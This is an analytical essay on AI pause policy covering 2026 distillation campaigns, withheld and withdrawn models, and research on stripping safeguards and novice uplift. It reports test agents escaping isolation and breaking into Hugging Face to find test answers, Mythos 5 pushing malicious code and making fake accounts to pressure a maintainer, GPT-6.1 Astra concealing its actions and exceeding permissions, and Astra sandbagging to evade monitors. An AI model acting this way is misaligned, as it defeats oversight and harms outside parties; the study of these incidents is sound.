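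The copy is usually worse than the original because it learns only from the original's answers to the prompts used, and a smaller model may not be able to reproduce everything in those answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote in April that foreign copies do not match the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

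Safeguards also transfer poorly to a model trained on another model's answers. The original developer's filters stay on its servers, and the copier can leave refusals out of the training data. Dangerous abilities may transfer better. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the saved answers contain little about either, because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its report gives no figures for the size of the effect.

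Those who copy models particularly want reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer, because they show the student model how to reach a result. Developers now often hide or summarise these traces. In October, Townsend (2026) reported in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers had found a flaw at OpenAI that could have made traces easier to use for distillation.

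### What the companies reported

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees were developing ways around its access restrictions, according to a memo quoted by Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters. Google (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models, and said such attempts came from researchers and companies around the world.

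Anthropic published the most detailed figures in its February and September 2026 reports. In these figures, an exchange is a prompt and Claude's answer.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
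| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Not all of these exchanges became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and saved at least part of the traffic for training.

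Detection has not stopped the copying. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies copying it used resellers with thousands of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that in June Anthropic had accused Alibaba-linked operators of collecting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Toner (2026) told the Senate in April that companies have had mixed success against misuse in general, partly because stricter checks make their products harder to use.

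Even Alibaba collected far less text than pretraining requires. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens, 151 million answers would total about 150 billion tokens, while a modern pretraining run uses tens of trillions. Distillation on this scale can save a company much of the cost of post-training, but the company still needs a good pretrained model and many chips.

### The September 2026 advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint cybersecurity advisory. The agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of the companies' development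 strategy.

In the advisory, the agencies allege that DeepSeek used American models to train its R1 and V3 models, and say this makes its published training cost of $5.6 million misleading. Moonshot allegedly used GPT-4o for its Kimi K2 model and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Alibaba and MiniMax allegedly copied skills such as software engineering in late 2025, and StepFun allegedly did the same for its Step 4 model between late 2025 and early 2026. The agencies say that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

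They advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use and share their findings with one another and with cloud providers. They also suggested subtly altering answers to suspected copiers to make the stolen data less useful.

Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in the second half of 2025, months after the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

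### Denials and doubts

China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations the next day, although spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

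China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless but defended distillation as a common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

It is also unsettled whether distillation counts as theft. The copiers broke the terms of service and, according to Anthropic, used stolen payment cards and access keys, but they took the model's answers rather than the file containing its weights. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside the company's own copyright settlement.

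The claim about Kimi K3 is the most contested. Kratsios made it in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers replied that there was no public evidence for it (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A Moonshot employee joked that the company must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

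Anthropic first released Fable 5 on 9 June, but the government's restrictions took it out of service for most of the month. Two or three weeks of access might be enough to collect data for a last round of post-training, but hardly enough to build a whole model. In its September account of Moonshot's campaign, Anthropic doesn't mention Fable and says most of the forwarded requests went to its Opus models.

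The broader accusation is better supported. Three American developers separately reported distillation attempts, and Anthropic says it matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. But outsiders can't check the records behind these attributions, and Anthropic uses the cases to argue for chip export controls, which it has long supported.

### Which pauses would end distillation

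A copier needs a teacher that will answer its questions, so a pause ends distillation only if it takes the teacher out of reach.

| Pause | Can outsiders keep distilling? |
|---|---|
| Training only | Yes, for as long as the model stays on sale |
| Research only | Yes, unless the rules also forbid training on another model's answers |
| Internal use only | Yes, if the model stays on sale |
| Public deployment, one developer | Not from that developer's models, but competitors' remain available |
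| Public deployment, all developers | Only from published weights, saved answers and any remaining private access |

A training-only moratorium might even help copiers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. During a moratorium, a copier could keep querying the same model until its own model had learned nearly everything it could. It could also use the model it was copying for research, as Alibaba used Claude to help develop training environments and study new model designs.

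A limit on the size of training runs wouldn't necessarily prevent distillation, in which a student model is trained on another model's outputs. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A student that uses 100 billion weights for each token could train on 150 billion tokens with about 9 × 10^22 operations, less than a tenth of the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. A treaty would need a separate rule for post-training or distillation, and inspectors would struggle to tell where a company's training data came from.

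Taking models out of public service seems to work much better against distillation. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public, compared with 151 million exchanges in attempts to distil its public models. It could have missed attempts made through an approved customer's account.

If only one company withdrew its model, however, copiers would turn to others. Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Zhipu's staff then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. Stopping the copying of a dangerous ability would require every developer whose model has it to restrict access.

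Some copying could continue even then. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought saved conversations with Claude from data vendors, and nobody can withdraw those. Anyone can also distil an open-weight model on their own computers. The American agencies list one such model, OpenAI's GPT-oss-20b, among those that Moonshot used.

Safety research during a late pause would give people less opportunity to collect a model's answers. Suppose a researcher receives 200 bytes of text per second from a protected model, the rate used earlier to show how many people a secure site could serve. At four bytes per token and 1,000 tokens per answer, recording this text continuously would yield 150,000 answers in about five weeks, as many as DeepSeek's campaign had collected by February. A cap designed to stop anyone copying the weights would not prevent this, so the site would have to limit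 what each person can ask and save.

Cutting off distillation could also push some copiers towards stealing the weights. In written testimony to Congress, Mahmood called the Chinese methods inherently escalatory and expected them eventually to involve substantial support from the state's security services. A developer should therefore secure a dangerous model's weights before it cuts off customers' access.

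## What happened in 2026 when dangerous models were held back

Between April and September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each withheld leading models from the public on safety grounds, and the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two more. None of these was a full pause, and each time somebody had to decide who could still use the model. In July, models being tested attacked outside targets they had not been told to attack.

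### Nine weeks of restricted access to Mythos Preview

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to a small group of partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was general-purpose, but the company thought it so good at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare, according to Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

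The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to WaveSpeedAI. Anthropic also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never done this for a model it wasn't selling. Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available but hoped eventually to offer others of the same class.

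Glasswing gave defenders a head start, as some advocates of a late pause recommend. But they also assume that the developer trains nothing stronger in the meantime, and Anthropic made no such promise. On 9 June it launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards against misuse, and Claude Mythos 5, a version for Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had gone from thinking no existing safeguards were sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months.

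It is hard to say whether nine weeks was long enough. Finding a flaw protects users only after the software's maker has written a fix and they have installed it, and the number of flaws found doesn't show how many have been fixed. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in June and judged Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but found it unclear how much the model helped in discovering them in practice. If other developers kept to the trend, defenders might have had seven months before a rival caught up. But Anthropic offered the public a comparable model after two months, with safeguards that preserved some of the defenders' advantage.

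### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both new models. Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or technology abroad, and can cover sharing technology with foreigners inside the country. DW reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic cut off all users because it had no reliable way to check their nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

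The government imposed export controls after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. But a senior official blamed the controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

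Anthropic had an interest in showing that the problem was minor, but it named the other models in its comparison, so outsiders with access to the Amazon report could repeat it. If the comparison is right, the government took a model away from everyone over something people could already do with competing models. But the government had less information on 12 June and could not have known whether the same method would also unlock more dangerous abilities.

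The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a filter to block the reported method. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had spent the time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026), which helps explain the decision's speed. Lutnick ended the restrictions with a letter telling an Anthropic executive that a licence was "no longer required", quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Because one department can start such a hold almost at once and end it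 just as easily, without having to show that the model has become safer, it would be a weak basis for a pause of several years.

Anthropic's account of the withdrawal describes only a loss of access and doesn't mention anyone moving or deleting the weights. The company could hardly have restored Fable 5 within a day if the weights had been in deep storage. Before the order, customers could also use the model through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. So during those weeks, a thief would probably have found the weights in much the same places as before.

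### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious incident of the year involved an internal research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used and that the company never meant to release. The prototype was similar in scale to OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, OpenAI was testing the prototype's hacking ability, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the most it could do. OpenAI ran many copies as agents, which were supposed to have no connection to the internet or to one another.

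The agents found a way onto the internet, passed discoveries to one another through an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind Hugging Face's dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing under similar conditions, played a smaller part.

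OpenAI (2026) said in an update to its first public statement that the agents also used four accounts on other companies' services. The agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company reported no effect on its products or customer data.

OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led investigators to the tests, but the staff on call advised that stopping them wasn't necessary. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team removed the access it knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

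An alert finally exposed the agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in. By then, they had had unauthorised internet access for 11 days. In that time, a connection capped at 63 kilobytes per second, the limit in the earlier secure enclave example, could have carried about 60 gigabytes, or 3 percent of a two-terabyte model. A fast, uncapped connection could have carried the whole model within hours. The agents were after test answers and may have had no route to any weights. Still, a developer that takes more than a week to notice an intrusion needs strict limits on outgoing data.

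OpenAI thinks its newer monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it also reports that the instructions and software around its commercial product can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test. Both findings are encouraging, but OpenAI reached them after it knew what had gone wrong. Testing a model's full abilities also requires turning off at least some of the protections that customers' versions have.

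This matters for late pauses because testing dangerous models is one of the main things researchers would do during one. The threat so far has mostly been a thief or a disloyal employee, but OpenAI's agents broke into another company without the help of either. Under an early pause, OpenAI would have run the same tests on models too weak to do that. A late pause avoids this hazard completely only if nobody runs the model, which would also mean giving up the safety research.

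### Finding every copy of the prototype

After the incident, OpenAI had to secure a dangerous model at short notice. It stopped the tests on 20 July. By 23 July, according to OpenAI, it had shut down all known work involving the prototype's model family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference for the prototype and for models derived from it.

On 28 July, OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and closed it to researchers. The next day, staff identified and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. This checkpoint, a saved version of a model's weights from one point in training, had seen little use. The company moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

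OpenAI took ten days from the first alert to deal with the last checkpoint it reported, even though it owned the servers, wanted to find every copy and had much of its staff working on the response. An inspector taking custody from a reluctant developer would probably need longer. OpenAI also kept the weights instead of deleting them, so someone has to keep guarding them.

### The British test of Mythos 5

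Also in July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Mythos 5 with internet access and with its safeguards against hacking turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says this did no harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its October assessment.

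When the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not fully carry over to real use.

In a third, smaller case that summer, OpenAI paused a pre-release model that had left its isolated environment and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The cases involved two developers' models and a government tester, so the problem isn't limited to one company's engineers. The British case is especially relevant because a late pause might well give institutes of this kind access to dangerous models.

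These three incidents can't be used to estimate the annual chance of escape, because nobody has published how many similar tests passed without trouble, and no model is reported to have gotten its weights out in any of them. Their main lesson is the value of isolation. The British testers had deliberately given the model a connection, and OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service that the company's engineers had provided for installing software. A network with no outside connection, which the draft SL5 standard requires, would have blocked both routes.

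### A partial pause in training

OpenAI responded to the break-in by stopping some of its training, which neither Anthropic nor the government had done in the spring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a part of post-training in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued, as Fortune (2026) also reported. In its account of the break-in, OpenAI said it had still not started the largest run by 26 August.

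The pause covered one stage of training at one company, and customers could use existing models throughout. It resembled a very short training-only moratorium more than the April and June holds, which restricted access but not training. OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems and widen its monitoring, so its security improved during the pause, as advocates of late pauses would hope.

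On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "critical" level of hacking ability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI slowed the release and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's means of controlling it.

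To keep using Astra while holding it back, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, isolated the work more strictly and required the model to pass an alignment test before staff could use it, according to its safety overview. Automated monitors had to check every use of the model with software tools. Staff were expected to stop the work if the monitors raised a top-priority alert and they could not rule out a problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the inference computing it covered. Much of the work on Astra stayed paused until engineers could move it to the new systems, and safety research moved first.

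A fifth more computing is a modest burden for a company that is otherwise spending less on training, but the monitors may become less reliable. They depend partly on a model's reasoning traces, and OpenAI found Astra's substantially harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring, it sometimes escaped detection by deliberately doing badly, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. A developer holding a more capable model would then need more monitoring, even though that monitoring would be less effective.

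OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after slowing it down. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers could still use its strongest hacking abilities.

### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

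On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model had concealed what it had and hadn't done during tasks and had acted on outside services without permission.

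This is the clearest case of a company cancelling a finished product because of its own tests, days or weeks before launch and without a government order. But cancelling a release mainly protects customers. Gangwar does not report what happened to the weights or whether employees could still use the model. If they could, the model was in much the same position as the prototype before July, except that OpenAI now had better monitoring.

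OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. So the cancellation delayed the company's next product by perhaps a month or two, and it left OpenAI with another set of weights to guard or delete.

### Withheld findings in cryptography

A dangerous model can also produce knowledge that is dangerous even without access to the model. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first, and they did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

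Each company now has two secrets to protect, the model weights and the attack methods. The attack methods are harder to guard, for the same reasons that insights about training are hard to guard, and locking away the models would not protect the methods.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third with a similar model might do the same, and it now knows from the announcement that there is something to find. How long the secret lasts therefore depends partly on how fast other developers catch up. If all developers paused, banks and governments would have more time to switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. A pause by these two companies alone would slow the others much less.

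An early pause would have prevented these models from finding the weaknesses, at least for a while, but it would also have left everyone relying on flawed algorithms without knowing it. For this danger, a late pause with few leaks could be better than an early one, since defenders get a warning and some time to act on it.

### How long the holds lasted

| Model | Who held it back, and when | Who kept access | Length of the hold | Training |
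|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic, 7 April | Glasswing partners | 63 days until a public model of the same class | No pause announced |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government, 12 June | No customers at first, then some American organisations | 19 days for Fable 5 | The order covered access only |
| OpenAI's research prototype | OpenAI, 20 to 25 July | Closed to researchers | At least a month | Stopped for this model and its derivatives |
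| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, 7 August | OpenAI staff, under new controls | 27 days | Partly paused |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, 28 September | Not disclosed | Release cancelled; successor in November | Work on later models continued |

A developer or government can cut off public access to a model within a day, because the developer controls the servers. OpenAI took more than a week to find and lock up the weights. Training is harder to classify, because OpenAI paused one stage for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer.

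The longest of these holds to end in a public release lasted 63 days. That is shorter than both the 3.6 months that Bostrom's model gives for a starting risk of only 5 percent and the SL5 Task Force's target time for switching to top-level security. The 2026 holds were too short to provide much evidence about the later stages of a long pause, when thieves have had years to try to steal the model and rivals may have caught up.

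The 2026 holds also ended under conditions that a long pause would have to change. Anthropic and OpenAI were competing throughout, and each returned to the market once it thought its safeguards were good enough. The government's only compulsory hold did not restrict training, and the company that stopped some training did so voluntarily and could restart at any time. No government has yet ordered a leading developer to stop training and had to maintain that order while the developer's rivals continued.

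## Experiments on models outside their developer's control

As far as is publicly known, nobody lost control of a model's weights during the holds of 2026. Experiments give some idea of what would have changed if somebody had. In some, researchers attack the safeguards of models whose weights they hold, as a thief would. Others are trials that compare people who can use a model with people who can't. Most of the models tested are small or more than a year old, so the results are a better guide to how a stolen model's danger would change than to how great it would be.

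### Removing safeguards

A model trained to refuse harmful requests usually still has the knowledge to answer them in its weights. A later owner can undo the refusals by fine-tuning the model, or training it further on a small set of chosen examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment that broke the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The attack also worked on Llama 2, an open-weight model. GPT-3.5 Turbo was vulnerable because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers. A developer can screen customers' examples or withdraw such a service, but it cannot do either once someone else has a copy of the weights.

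Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. Unlearning is meant to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Neither has held up well. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), attackers have consistently undone the best methods within dozens of steps, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the limit for the best unlearning methods at several hundred steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that some methods failed after fine-tuning on only ten examples unrelated to the dangerous subject.

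In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two defences on models of 1 to 8 billion weights and found that simple, well-known attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. Leading models are roughly a hundred times larger and might not behave the same way, but they also contain more dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover.

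A leaked copy could also make the version still in service easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may use open weights to look for flaws in similar closed models, where flaws are harder to find from outside. If a model leaked during a pause, the developer might have to assume that the safeguards on its own service are weaker.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

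In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous material by filtering their training data. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the most strictly filtered model, they removed every document containing at least two terms from a list linked to biological threats, 8 to 9 percent of the total. The filtered models knew much less about those threats than an unfiltered model but did equally well on unrelated subjects.

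O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models with post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened the post-training defences but had no effect on the filtered models.

However, the attack took only 17 hours on two chips and used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. A real attacker could use much more computing time and text. Filtered models could also still reason about dangerous information that a user supplied, and no combination of defences withstood an attack that both supplied such information and fine-tuned the model.

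Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that a short attack requiring few resources can remove most of filtering's advantage. After the attack, the filtered and unfiltered models each answered 69 percent of the questions in the training set correctly. On other questions, the filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60 percent. These results weaken the case for filtering but don't refute it, because each attack was run only three times.

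Even if filtering works, a developer can't apply it to a model that already exists, because the data has to be filtered before pretraining. If a late pause begins with a dangerous, unfiltered model, the developer has only the weaker post-training defences. An early pause would give researchers time to find out whether filtering works on large models before anyone trains a dangerous one. Filtering would probably suit biology better than hacking, since a model that can't hack would have to lack much of what makes it useful for programming.

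### How much a model helps novices in biology

Once a model's safeguards are gone, its danger depends partly on how much it helps people without expertise. The most reliable way to measure this is a randomised trial, which assigns participants by chance to use either AI or only ordinary resources.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' misuse filters switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it, though the AI group got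 further at nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Nine people completed the core tasks, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Some readers concluded that laboratory work depends on manual skill that a chatbot can't teach, and others that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found a good deal of support for the second view. The models often gave wrong advice on a planning step that required no laboratory work. Only 29 of the 77 people with AI ended up with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. That is a success rate of 41 percent for the hands-on part, compared with about 21 percent (12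 of 56) implied by the original count. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

AI helped novices far more with biology problems they could solve on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. About nine in ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards.

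Writing a laboratory plan falls between solving problems on a computer and doing the laboratory work. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the British institute that later tested Mythos 5, found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with those using only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* described this as "almost five times more likely", which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities. If 20 percent of the internet-only group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54 percent of the AI group did. The institute also said that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help, but its report gives few details of the supporting studies.

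High scores on knowledge tests don't reliably predict laboratory results. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), yet the laboratory trial that summer found no clear benefit from leading models. Many of these tests have also become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about models and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones.

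A person who completed every task in the laboratory trial would still be a long way from having a weapon, and most people who could make a weapon never would. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* took this into account. They expected that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

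Judged only by the risk from novices in biology, a pause in mid-2025 would therefore probably have been early. But Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers had released newer models by then. A government that waited for such a trial before pausing would be acting on evidence about outdated models. The trials also leave out experts, who might need much less help to cause a catastrophe.

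### How much a model helps people hack

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial of hacking, run for the British institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill attempted three full attack sequences, half of them with AI. Most differences in completion rates were too small to be statistically significant, and hardly anyone finished the harder sequences. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants.

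Half of the participants with AI access ran into refusals, and 40 percent of that half had to follow up at least three times. A stolen copy of the same model without safeguards would not have slowed them down this way, so the trial probably understates the help a thief would get.

A few months later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running models as agents, on the same challenges, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with very little human guidance and no expert knowledge in the instructions. Both the models and the software around them had changed since the earlier trial, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from each. The target systems were also passive, and nobody monitored them for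 intruders the way a bank or power company would.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a more open-ended test. They recruited 40 people for penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a network to find its weaknesses, and paired them by experience. One person in each pair could use Claude Code running a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. After eight hours, 13 of the 20 people with AI had found a weakness on the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. The participants weren't necessarily novices, so the result may be more relevant to people who already know something about hacking.

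AI also made people less careful about their targets. Of the 20 with AI, 15 tested systems that were off limits, compared with 2 of the others. If defenders used a strong model to look for flaws during a late pause, even well-meaning defenders could attack systems they had no permission to touch.

### Why the same weights can become more dangerous

An attacker needs to remove a model's safeguards only once. A trial measures how much the model helps people at the time of the trial, but a frozen model could become more dangerous after the pause if people learn to get more out of the same weights. An early pause therefore needs the safety margin described above.

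Suppose models become catastrophically dangerous at a level of ability that currently takes 10^26 operations of training to reach, and a pause begins when the strongest model has used 10^25. If better post-training and tools are eventually worth a fourfold increase in training, that model will perform like one trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, which is still below the dangerous level. If they are worth a fifteenfold increase, it will perform like one trained with 1.5 × 10^26 and become dangerous during the pause. These multipliers are invented, but the real ones determine how far below the dangerous level training has to stop.

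*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic estimates of how much a model can be improved after its initial training. It reviewed techniques such as better prompting and access to tools. Most improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The models studied were far weaker than today's. Developers now build many of the same techniques into a model before release, which may leave less for later owners to gain.

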